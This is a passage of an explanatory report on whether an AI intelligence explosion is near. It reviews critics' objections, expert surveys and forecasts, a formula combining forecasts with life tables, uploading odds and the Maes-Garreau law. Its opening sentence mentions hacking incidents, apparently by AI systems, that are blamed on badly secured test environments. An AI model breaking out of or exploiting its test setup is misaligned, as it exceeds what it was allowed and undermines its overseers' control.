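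Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blames the hacking incidents on badly secured test environments and sees no sign of superintelligence in them. He accepts that AI is slowly starting to do most of the work of improving AI, but notes that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so since the first compilers. Compilers made programming much faster without causing an intelligence explosion, so his comparison fits Company A well. It would no longer fit if AI also decided which improvements to try and made each new system better at deciding.

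The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the idea that AI has passed the Singularity "laughable". He takes the Singularity to mean a step beyond AI that matches human experts at everything. He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up ten tasks to test for expert-level ability, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. These are reasonable tests of human-level AI, but an intelligence explosion might start below that level, because improving AI doesn't require skills such as screenwriting.

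In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) makes an objection closer to the definition used here. He accepts that AI can now improve parts of its own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the model it runs on. But people set the goals, and he considers this radically different from a self-sustaining process. He compares it to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but can't get them to work together as a living thing.

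He also asks what goal anyone could have given a machine to make it invent calculus or general relativity. This argument is less convincing, because natural selection produced Newton and Einstein without any such goal. An intelligence explosion might also go a long way through ordinary improvements in training and software, without that kind of new theory. His distinction between improved parts and a self-sustaining process still holds, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a self-sustaining process.

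Critics also point to a financial motive to exaggerate. Crowcroft says that Musk and the AI companies are "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat", and Mint notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a motive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false, and Altman can see data that outsiders can't. Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to publish how fast the efficiency of their software is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Altman would have a much stronger case if those figures showed progress speeding up by more than the extra staff and chips could explain, and if this continued from one generation of models to the next.

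## What surveys and experts say

Many organizations have asked people who work on AI what they expect, but few have asked about a Singularity. Most have asked about human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could arrive well before an intelligence explosion or after one has begun.

The longest series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, explains in the group's *FAQ* that she surveyed authors of AI papers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, and the 2024 results came out in September 2026. The main question has stayed almost the same, and it defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). An earlier survey by the philosophers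 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a lower standard, requiring only that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026, questions a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it as news comes in. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* report the results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on long interviews instead of a questionnaire.

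Other surveys asked for opinions but not dates. Fortune (2025) reported on one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and Tech Brew (2025) reported on another that compared AI researchers with the British public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* covers people outside the field, some of them serving in the US government.

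| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, mostly AI researchers | When can machines do most professions as well as a typical person? | 50% year 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | When can machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% year 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task, as in 2016 | 50% year 2060 |
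| | | When can machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% year 2164 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task | 50% year 2047 |
| | | Every occupation | 50% year 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Every task | 50% year 2042 |
| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | More than three-quarters thought it unlikely |
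| Survey in Tech Brew, 2025 | AI researchers | Will AI research inevitably lead to AGI? | 51% said yes |
| Field and colleagues, August–September 2025 | 25 AI researchers | Do you expect an intelligence explosion? | 2 dismissed self-improving AI; 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth |
| FRI, April–May 2026 | Expert panel and superforecasters | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; if so, 50% year 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
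| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | When will "weakly general AI" exist? | August 2028 |
| | About 1,900 forecasters | When will the first general AI exist? | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | When will AGI exist? | 22% said it already does; 44% said within five years |
| | | When will AI be able to improve itself with little human help? | 26% said it already can; 21% said within two years |
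| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 national security practitioners | When will AGI-like systems exist? | Most said within a few years |

### Every task or every occupation

In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different questions and got two very different dates each time. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, for which being human is itself an advantage.

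The respondents put the date when machines could do every occupation 69 years after the date when they could do every task. It shouldn't be later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. The gap was only 10 years when respondents gave dates for a 10% chance, which were 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation.

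Nobody knows for certain why this happens. The people who forecast full automation first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and tried to think of one that machines would take over last, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Someone asked about "every task" might picture writing a report or driving a van and forget about calming a frightened patient. People may also think a job involves more than its separate tasks, because a surgeon has to decide which task to do next and take responsibility for the outcome.

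Whatever the reason, the respondents can't have had a firm date in mind, or both questions would have produced it. A reader who takes 2047 as the experts' view should know that a different wording would have produced a date in the next century. Averaging the two dates wouldn't help, because there is no reason to think the two errors are equal.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, also mixes up the definitions. It rightly warns that wording has a large effect, but it describes the 2023 question about tasks in the words that Müller and Bostrom used for their lower standard. Machines could do most professions as well as a typical person long before they could do every task better than anyone. So although Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance at 50% by 2040, and the latest AI Impacts figure is 2042, the similar dates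 don't show that opinion has hardly changed in a decade.

The 50% years also hide a lot of disagreement. AI Impacts fits a curve of probability over time to each person's answers, then averages the curves. Suppose half the respondents were sure machines would do every task by 2035, and the other half were sure this wouldn't happen before 2100. The average would reach 50% in 2035, although nobody thought the chance by then was near 50%. Real answers are less extreme, but AI Impacts reports that individuals "disagreed a lot".

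### What the other forecasts assume

FRI's panel counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's 50% year of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if so, would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional 50% year would be later than 2050.

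AI Impacts' dates are based on a different assumption, that scientific work continues without serious disruption. Anyone who thinks a war or a ban is fairly likely should expect a later date than they would give under that assumption.

The Metaculus forecasts depend on specific tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the first general AI, it also has to pass a harder, two-hour conversation test and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The extra tests are a large part of why the second date is four years later. An AI that took over AI research but couldn't build the car wouldn't count, so an intelligence explosion could begin before any system passes all the tests, and earlier than the forecast date.

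The Cybernews respondents gave earlier dates for AGI than the other researchers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have held both views, which means they expected the breakthrough soon or thought it had already happened.

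Cybernews also asked about recursive self-improvement, which it defined as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. Thirty-five percent of respondents expected this in 3 to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. The median answer falls in the 3-to-25-year range, so it could be anywhere from 2029 to 2051.

The 26% who thought AI could already improve itself may not have meant that a Singularity had begun. A respondent might count AI leading a quarter of a company's research as self-improvement, even if progress there isn't accelerating. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence already existed, and 69.6% thought it would need a breakthrough. The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the true share of researchers who think AI can already improve itself could easily be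 from 18% to 35%.

### What would follow human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked more directly about an intelligence explosion. It presented respondents with an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%).

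In 2022, 54% chose "about even chance" or one of the two higher options, compared with 51% in 2016. A majority did so again in 2023. Some of these respondents may have thought the argument was probably wrong, because "about even chance" covers everything from 41% to 60%. Someone who gave it a 45% chance in 2022 would be part of the 54%.

AI Impacts also asked respondents what would happen if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within 30 years of that point. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions in the same period was 60%. In the 2016 round, the median chances of these outcomes within two years were only 20% and 10%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given similar answers,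 with a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years.

AI researchers have therefore tended to expect human-level AI to lead to far more capable machines, but not immediately. Most survey respondents thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow within a couple of years, so adding that time to a survey's date for human-level AI does not give their forecast for superintelligence.

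None of these questions quite matches the definition of a Singularity used here. The argument about feedback concerns technology in general, but AI software could improve explosively without making all technological progress ten times faster in five years. A tenfold speed-up over 30 years could also come from AI gradually spreading through the economy, without each generation of AI building a more capable one. The questions are also conditional, so a respondent could give an 80% chance of a speed-up after human-level AI while thinking that human-level AI is centuries away.

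### Interviews about intelligence explosions

Field and colleagues used a definition closer to the one in this report. They described an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI faster than before, until the process no longer needs people. They asked 25 researchers, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" Seven worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and another four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

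Almost all participants thought that AI could in principle improve itself, but they disagreed about how far this would go. In 16 interviews, participants cited technical limits as a reason to doubt that growth would be explosive. These limits included computing power, mentioned in 11 interviews, and data, mentioned in five. Twenty participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but that doesn't mean they thought explosive growth was likely.

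Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. The doubters questioned the last step. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out experiments and deciding which ideas are worth trying, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas the most valuable ideas are exceptional. Two participants thought that AI would easily produce ideas but have difficulty rejecting the bad ones. A researcher at an AI company was more hopeful, saying that models had recently begun to rank their own answers and that once they did this well enough, the shortage of human time would stop holding back progress.

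This disagreement is about the same "taste" that Cunningham and colleagues identified as a possible bottleneck. Counting participants can't settle it, but their answers suggest what evidence might change their minds. One participant proposed testing whether AI can judge research ideas in fields it hasn't been trained on. The PhD student would be impressed if AI proposed a new way of training models and showed that it worked on a model with 30 billion adjustable values.

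Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies attributed the split to having watched progress from close up and seen earlier objections fail. One thought it ironic that academics were less aware of what was happening than many politicians. Company researchers also said that believers often leave academia to join AI companies, while more sceptical participants said that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Academics face pressure too, and one academic said that anyone who raised the subject might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics risked losing funding.

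These explanations could all be true, but they don't establish who is right. The companies' researchers have better evidence about their own systems, and outsiders may see less of it in future. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expect companies to increasingly reserve AI that can do advanced research for internal use. The results section gives a lower figure, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question. If companies do keep such AI to themselves, academics will find it harder to check whether the companies' confidence is justified.

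The interviews are a good source of arguments, but they don't reliably show how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86% of them declined or didn't reply. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including an AI safety training programme. Field did the main analysis of the transcripts alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to help sort participants into categories. The team says it makes no claim about a consensus. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they don't reflect the advances and incidents of 2026.

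### Named experts

Some of the best-known researchers now take rapid automation seriously. In September 2026 more than 20 of them published a paper on the pace of AI progress. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that by mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will be automating research projects that take months. That would be a large step beyond the tasks of a day or two that METR can measure now, but it wouldn't by itself mean that progress would keep accelerating.

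In May 2026, Clark put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This forecast is unusually useful because it concerns machines designing machines and will soon turn out right or wrong. But it could come true without an intelligence explosion, if the successor were only slightly better and took just as long to build as the last one.

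Other predictions are about superintelligence itself. Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks it could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He told an audience in October 2026 that AI's abilities are "spiky": models are in many ways already superintelligent at mathematics but still fall short on common sense. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, a November article for the defence news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

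A forecast that AGI "could" arrive by some date, or "as soon as" that date, gives only the early end of a range. The forecaster may think that AGI won't become more likely than not until decades later, so the forecast can't be proved wrong when the date passes. By March 2025, according to Fortune, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Late in 2026, his supporters could point to the 22% of Cybernews respondents who think that AGI exists, and his critics to the majority who don't. But even universal agreement that AGI didn't exist wouldn't prove him wrong, because he had said only that it could come by then.

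The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most prominent sceptic. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that people wouldn't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. He still held this view in September 2026. Many academics seemed to agree with him when the AAAI survey was taken. But his claim is about one method, so someone can agree with it and still expect a better method within ten years, perhaps found with the help of language models. It is therefore a stronger argument against the shortest forecasts than against a Singularity in this century.

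Some executives are sceptical too. Gizmodo reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Suleyman's remark is hard to use as a forecast, because he might mean that the pursuit will fail or that nobody should want it to succeed.

Experts also revise their forecasts, sometimes to later dates. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the research group AI Futures published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Gary Marcus called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In December the group postponed its forecast dates by about three years and forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity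 ever builds'*. Kokotajlo explained that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

He added that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 even when they published the scenario. This is consistent with building the scenario around 2027 as the most likely year, because the most likely year can easily come before the year when the total probability reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Readers who remember only a scenario's title will think its writers were more confident than they were.

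### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 completed the survey, and the other 85% could have had completely different views. AI Impacts compared different groups of researchers and found that most responded at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely. The comparison can't rule one out, because even among professors of the same age in the same country, those who care more about the future of AI may be more likely to reply.

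Selection also happens earlier, because people who expect AI to achieve little are less likely to spend their careers on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. But surveying other people isn't clearly better. The national security practitioners mostly expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, which is earlier than most surveys of AI researchers predict. They may be responding to more recent events or repeating what AI companies have told them.

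The researchers whose survey Tech Brew reported would probably suspect the second. They think that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views in the field, and that distance from the research makes people more enthusiastic about it. Field and colleagues found that the people closest to the most advanced systems were the most convinced, which looks like the opposite. Both could be right if working on a system and selling it each make people more confident, for different reasons.

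Financial interests are a reason to discount some forecasts, but they can bias forecasts in either direction. Employees of AI companies often own shares that would be worth far more if investors expected superintelligence, while companies that sell ordinary software have an interest in persuading customers that nothing is about to replace it. FRI's superforecasters have less at stake, and the year by which they give a 50% chance is only three years earlier than the experts'. This is mildly reassuring about the experts' motives, but it isn't strong evidence that either group is right, because both read the same news and may well read each other's forecasts.

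Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that the scenarios were vague about what the hypothetical AI could do and when. Grace answered that knowing whether researchers are worried about human extinction is important. That is a good reason to ask the question, but a vague question is still hard to interpret. The phrase "vastly better than humans at all professions" is also vague.

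### How earlier forecasts have fared

AI has a long history of premature forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The same year, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. This history is a reason to doubt current forecasts of superintelligence by 2028.

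More recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to VentureBeat, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22 years (2045) and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years (2050). In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that the others could contain errors, and journals haven't yet had time to judge them, but AI has probably reached the first milestone almost two decades early. OpenAI has also claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems, but mathematicians still need to examine it.

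Experts were already divided in 2025 about how fast AI would progress. In an FRI survey that year, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. FRI has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

One of the company researchers in Field and colleagues' interviews made a better forecast by extending a trend. The researcher assumed that the length of task AI can complete half the time would double every four months, and thought it might take five more doublings to reach 40 hours. This implies a length of about 1.25 hours in late summer 2025 and about 5 hours by the following May. METR's figure for that May was at least 16 hours. Many academics would have considered this researcher an optimist, yet progress on these tasks was faster than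 he or she expected.

AI Impacts' respondents have also moved their forecasts earlier. The year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved from 2060 to 2047 in the 14 months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT was released, and to 2042 in the next 14 months. Some of the move to 2047 may have come from asking different people, since AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in two leading conferences or journals in 2022 and in six in 2023.

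This trend isn't a good reason to expect an earlier date from the next survey either. If researchers could foresee good reasons to expect AI sooner, they should already expect it sooner. Forecasts that use all the available evidence should be as likely to move later as earlier, and AI Futures' forecast did move later in 2025. A long run of changes in one direction would show that respondents were too slow to learn from events, but there have been only two changes, after six years with almost none.

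The forecasts that turned out too cautious were mostly about mathematics, programming and benchmarks, where a computer can quickly check an answer and companies can train models on the result. "Every task" includes many that are harder to check, such as choosing which line of research to pursue for the next five years. Researchers could still be predicting those too early, even though their forecast for theorems was 19 years too late.

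## From a forecast date to a chance within one lifetime

A forecast such as "50% by 2050" gives everyone the same date, but a 60-year-old is much less likely than a 20-year-old to be alive in 2050. To turn the forecast into one person's chance of living to see a Singularity, we have to combine it with a life table. We also need the chance that human-level AI arrives at all, and the chance that an intelligence explosion follows.

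### From a conditional date to a chance by 2050

FRI's expert panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the remaining 40% were spread evenly over 2051 to 2099, the total would reach 50% in about 2063.

Even the 40% is only a rough guide, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers. Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century, and respectively a 50%, 90% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But if we multiply each person's own two answers, we get 48%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 48%. If the 95% and 50% forecasters swapped their second answers, the original medians would stay the same, but the results would be 19%, 72% and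 25%, with a median of 25%.

If a survey publishes only its medians, readers can't tell these cases apart. The organizers could avoid the problem by combining each respondent's answers before taking a median, or by asking directly for the chance by 2050.

### The formula

For a person of a given age,

P(Singularity within a lifetime) = P(H) × P(E) × Σ f(t) × L(t).

P(H) is the chance that human-level AI ever arrives, and P(E) is the chance that an intelligence explosion follows if it does. Tadepalli's 49% can't be used as P(E), because it is a share of simulated cases and not a probability.

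The rest of the formula deals with timing. f(t) is the chance that human-level AI arrives in year t, given that it arrives at all, so the values of f(t) for all years add up to 1. L(t) is the chance that the person is alive in year t. We multiply f(t) by L(t) for each year, and the Σ means that we add up the results.

Suppose f(t) is about 2.1% for 2040 and 1.0% for 2060. Someone who turns 60 at the end of 2026 has an 82% chance of being alive in 2040, so that year adds 1.7 percentage points to the sum. The same person has only a 16% chance of being alive in 2060, so that year adds less than 0.2 percentage points. The simpler method of comparing the 50% year with the person's average date of death would ignore the chance that the AI comes early or that the person lives to 95.

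The formula assumes that the explosion begins in the year human-level AI arrives. It also leaves out any explosion that starts below human level, which Chalmers thinks is possible in principle.

### Chances of survival

Arias and colleagues calculate how many of 100,000 newborns would reach each age at 2024 death rates. They find that 96,428 would reach 40 and 58,997 would reach 80. A 40-year-old's chance of reaching 80 is therefore 58,997 divided by 96,428, or 61%. The same method gives the following chances for Americans who turn 20, 40 or 60 at the end of 2026.

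| Age at the end of 2026 | Alive at the end of 2036 | 2046 | 2066 | 2086 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 60% |
| 40 | 97% | 92% | 61% | 2% |
| 60 | 88% | 67% | 2% | 0% |

These figures combine men and women. A 60-year-old woman has a 72% chance of reaching 80, and a 60-year-old man has a 61% chance. The chances are different for someone with a serious illness or unusually good health.

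### An illustrative table

The other inputs are much less certain than the life table, so several values are worth trying. The three sets of dates below all assume that human-level AI arrives at some point. Each spreads half the probability evenly before the 50% year and half evenly after it.

| Dates | First half of the probability | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2027–2035 | 2036–2065 |
| Middle | 2027–2050 | 2051–2099 |
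| Late | 2027–2100 | 2101–2200 |

The middle dates have the same 50% year as FRI's experts. The early dates are a little later than the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI, and the late dates are closer to the answers AI Impacts got when it asked about every occupation. P(H) is 80% throughout.

The next table is illustrative. It shows what the assumptions imply, and it isn't a forecast.

| Dates | Age at the end of 2026 | Alive when human-level AI arrives, if it does | Sees a Singularity if P(E) is 20% | If P(E) is 50% | If P(E) is 80% |
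|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 98% | 16% | 39% | 63% |
| | 40 | 92% | 15% | 37% | 59% |
| | 60 | 72% | 12% | 29% | 46% |
| Middle | 20 | 86% | 14% | 34% | 55% |
| | 40 | 66% | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| | 60 | 45% | 7% | 18% | 29% |
| Late | 20 | 40% | 6% | 16% | 26% |
| | 40 | 28% | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| | 60 | 16% | 3% | 6% | 10% |

For example, under the middle dates, a 40-year-old has a 66.3% chance of being alive when human-level AI arrives, if it does. If P(E) is 50%, that person's chance of seeing a Singularity is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.663, or about 27%.

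Someone who can't choose between the sets of dates can give them equal weight. If P(E) is 50%, a 40-year-old's chance is then about 25%.

### Which input matters most

Raising P(E) from 20% to 80% multiplies every result by four. Moving from the late dates to the early ones multiplies the result by about 2.4 at age 20, 3.3 at age 40 and 4.6 at age 60. The chance of an explosion therefore matters most at ages 20 and 40, while the dates matter slightly more at 60. P(H) matters less, since raising it from 80% to 95% increases every result by less than a fifth.

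This is awkward, because P(E) is also the input with the least evidence behind it.

The inputs may also be related. Someone who expects human-level AI early because machines are already speeding up AI research will probably also give an explosion a high chance, while someone who expects it late because research keeps getting harder will probably give an explosion a low chance. For a 40-year-old, the result might be 59% on the first view and 4% on the second. Survival is also partly related to the dates, since a major war could both delay AI and kill many people.

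A delay between human-level AI and the explosion would lower these chances, especially for older people. With the middle dates and a P(E) of 50%, a ten-year delay would cut the 60-year-old's chance from 18% to 12%. Most researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions expected some delay before machines became vastly better than people.

### Uploading within a lifetime

Living to see a Singularity isn't the same as living to be uploaded, so the calculation needs further factors.

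The next table starts from the middle dates with a P(E) of 50%. It adds three assumptions, purely for illustration: uploading would take ten years to develop after a Singularity, there is a 50% chance of anyone developing it by then, and an uploaded person has a 50% chance of surviving as the same conscious person.

| | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives to see a Singularity | 34% | 27% | 18% |
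| Is also alive ten years later | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| And can upload by then | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| And would survive uploading | 8% | 5% | 3% |

The chance in the last row is less than a quarter of the chance in the first at every age, even though none of the added assumptions is especially pessimistic. A person who would accept only gradual uploading should probably use a longer delay.

The second row assumes ordinary death rates for the ten years after the Singularity, which may be too pessimistic. If superintelligent machines kept everyone alive for those ten years, the 60-year-old's final figure would be 4.5% instead of 3%.

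The table leaves out the chance that people could upload without a Singularity. Including it would add little if emulation arrives around 2125, as the median neuroscientist expects, because today's 20-year-olds would be nearly 120. Brain preservation would let people wait longer, but anyone relying on it would need to replace L(t) with the chance that their brain remained intact and somebody still wanted to revive it.

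### Why assumed life extension doesn't count

Counting extra years of life that depend on the Singularity itself is circular, and it can change the answer a great deal.

With the late dates and a P(E) of 50%, the table gives a 60-year-old a 6% chance. This person would have to live until the Singularity without its medicine, so L(t) should not be set to 1 for every year, even if the Singularity would let people live indefinitely. Doing so would raise the chance to 40%, the same as for a newborn. With these dates, human-level AI is more likely than not to arrive after 2086, if it arrives at all, and this person would then be over 120.

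L(t) must therefore be the chance of being alive in year t if the Singularity hasn't happened yet. After it happens, the calculation can include longer lives, so the uploading example could assume fewer deaths in the ten years after the Singularity.

Forecasting longer lives from other causes isn't circular. Ordinary medicine might improve, or AI might help to find treatments without taking over its own development. De Grey's longevity escape velocity could also come before a Singularity. But each of these forecasts needs its own evidence, and the official projections of life expectancy are modest. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) reports the US Social Security Administration's projection that period life expectancy at birth will rise from 78.9 years in 2026 to 85.3 in 2100, and that life expectancy at age 65 will rise from 19.7 further years to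 23.6.

The figures in the illustrative table are probably a little too low for younger people because the baseline leaves out these improvements. Today's 40-year-olds will turn 65 around 2051, and Bye and colleagues project that people reaching 65 that year will live another 22.0 years on average, about two more than the 2026 period figure.

Ten extra years of life would be a much bigger change. Between 1940 and 2026, Americans' life expectancy at 65 rose by only seven years. If every death in the life table came ten years later, the chance of seeing a Singularity, using the middle dates and a P(E) of 50%, would change as follows.

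| Age at the end of 2026 | Current life table | Every death ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 37% |
| 40 | 27% | 31% |
| 60 | 18% | 23% |

The 60-year-old gains most from those ten years, because more of the possible dates fall near the end of that person's life. Even so, raising P(E) from 50% to 65% would help just as much.

### The Maes-Garreau law

The hope of escaping death could also distort the forecast dates. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* accuses believers of predicting great advances within a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting".

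Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made this suspicion precise in a 1993 talk. She found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for all of them. Maes didn't publish the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how she chose the people or how close the matches were.

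Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope. Kelly's "Maes-Garreau law" holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He collected predictions of the Singularity and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecasters lived to be 100.

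This is weak support, because only about 2% of Americans reach 100 at current death rates, and half of the predictions fell outside even a lifetime that long. Kelly's version of the law is also too loose to be a good test for wishful thinking. A 25-year-old who expects human-level AI in 20 years has predicted it within their lifetime, but could have named a date 30 years later and still expected to see it. A cluster of dates just before the forecasters' expected deaths would be more suspicious.

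Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such a cluster. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI, if there was one, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For the 55 predictions where the forecaster's year of death could be estimated, Armstrong and Sotala compared that year with the predicted one.

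Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the data didn't support the law. They don't say how many matches to expect by chance, but if the gaps had been spread evenly over 60 years, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window, not many fewer than the 12 they found. Armstrong's forum post *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier version of the analysis, found six matches among 37 predictions.

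AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a different test on a later version of the data. If everyone expected AI around the time of their own death, older people would predict a much shorter wait than younger people. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be strongly negative, but the actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

AI Impacts points out that these tests concern human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. Uploading or a Singularity might, so people could be more prone to wishful thinking about those. The tests are good evidence against a general habit of predicting that AI will arrive near the end of one's own life, but they don't rule out that bias in forecasts of uploading, the subject of Maes's lost data.

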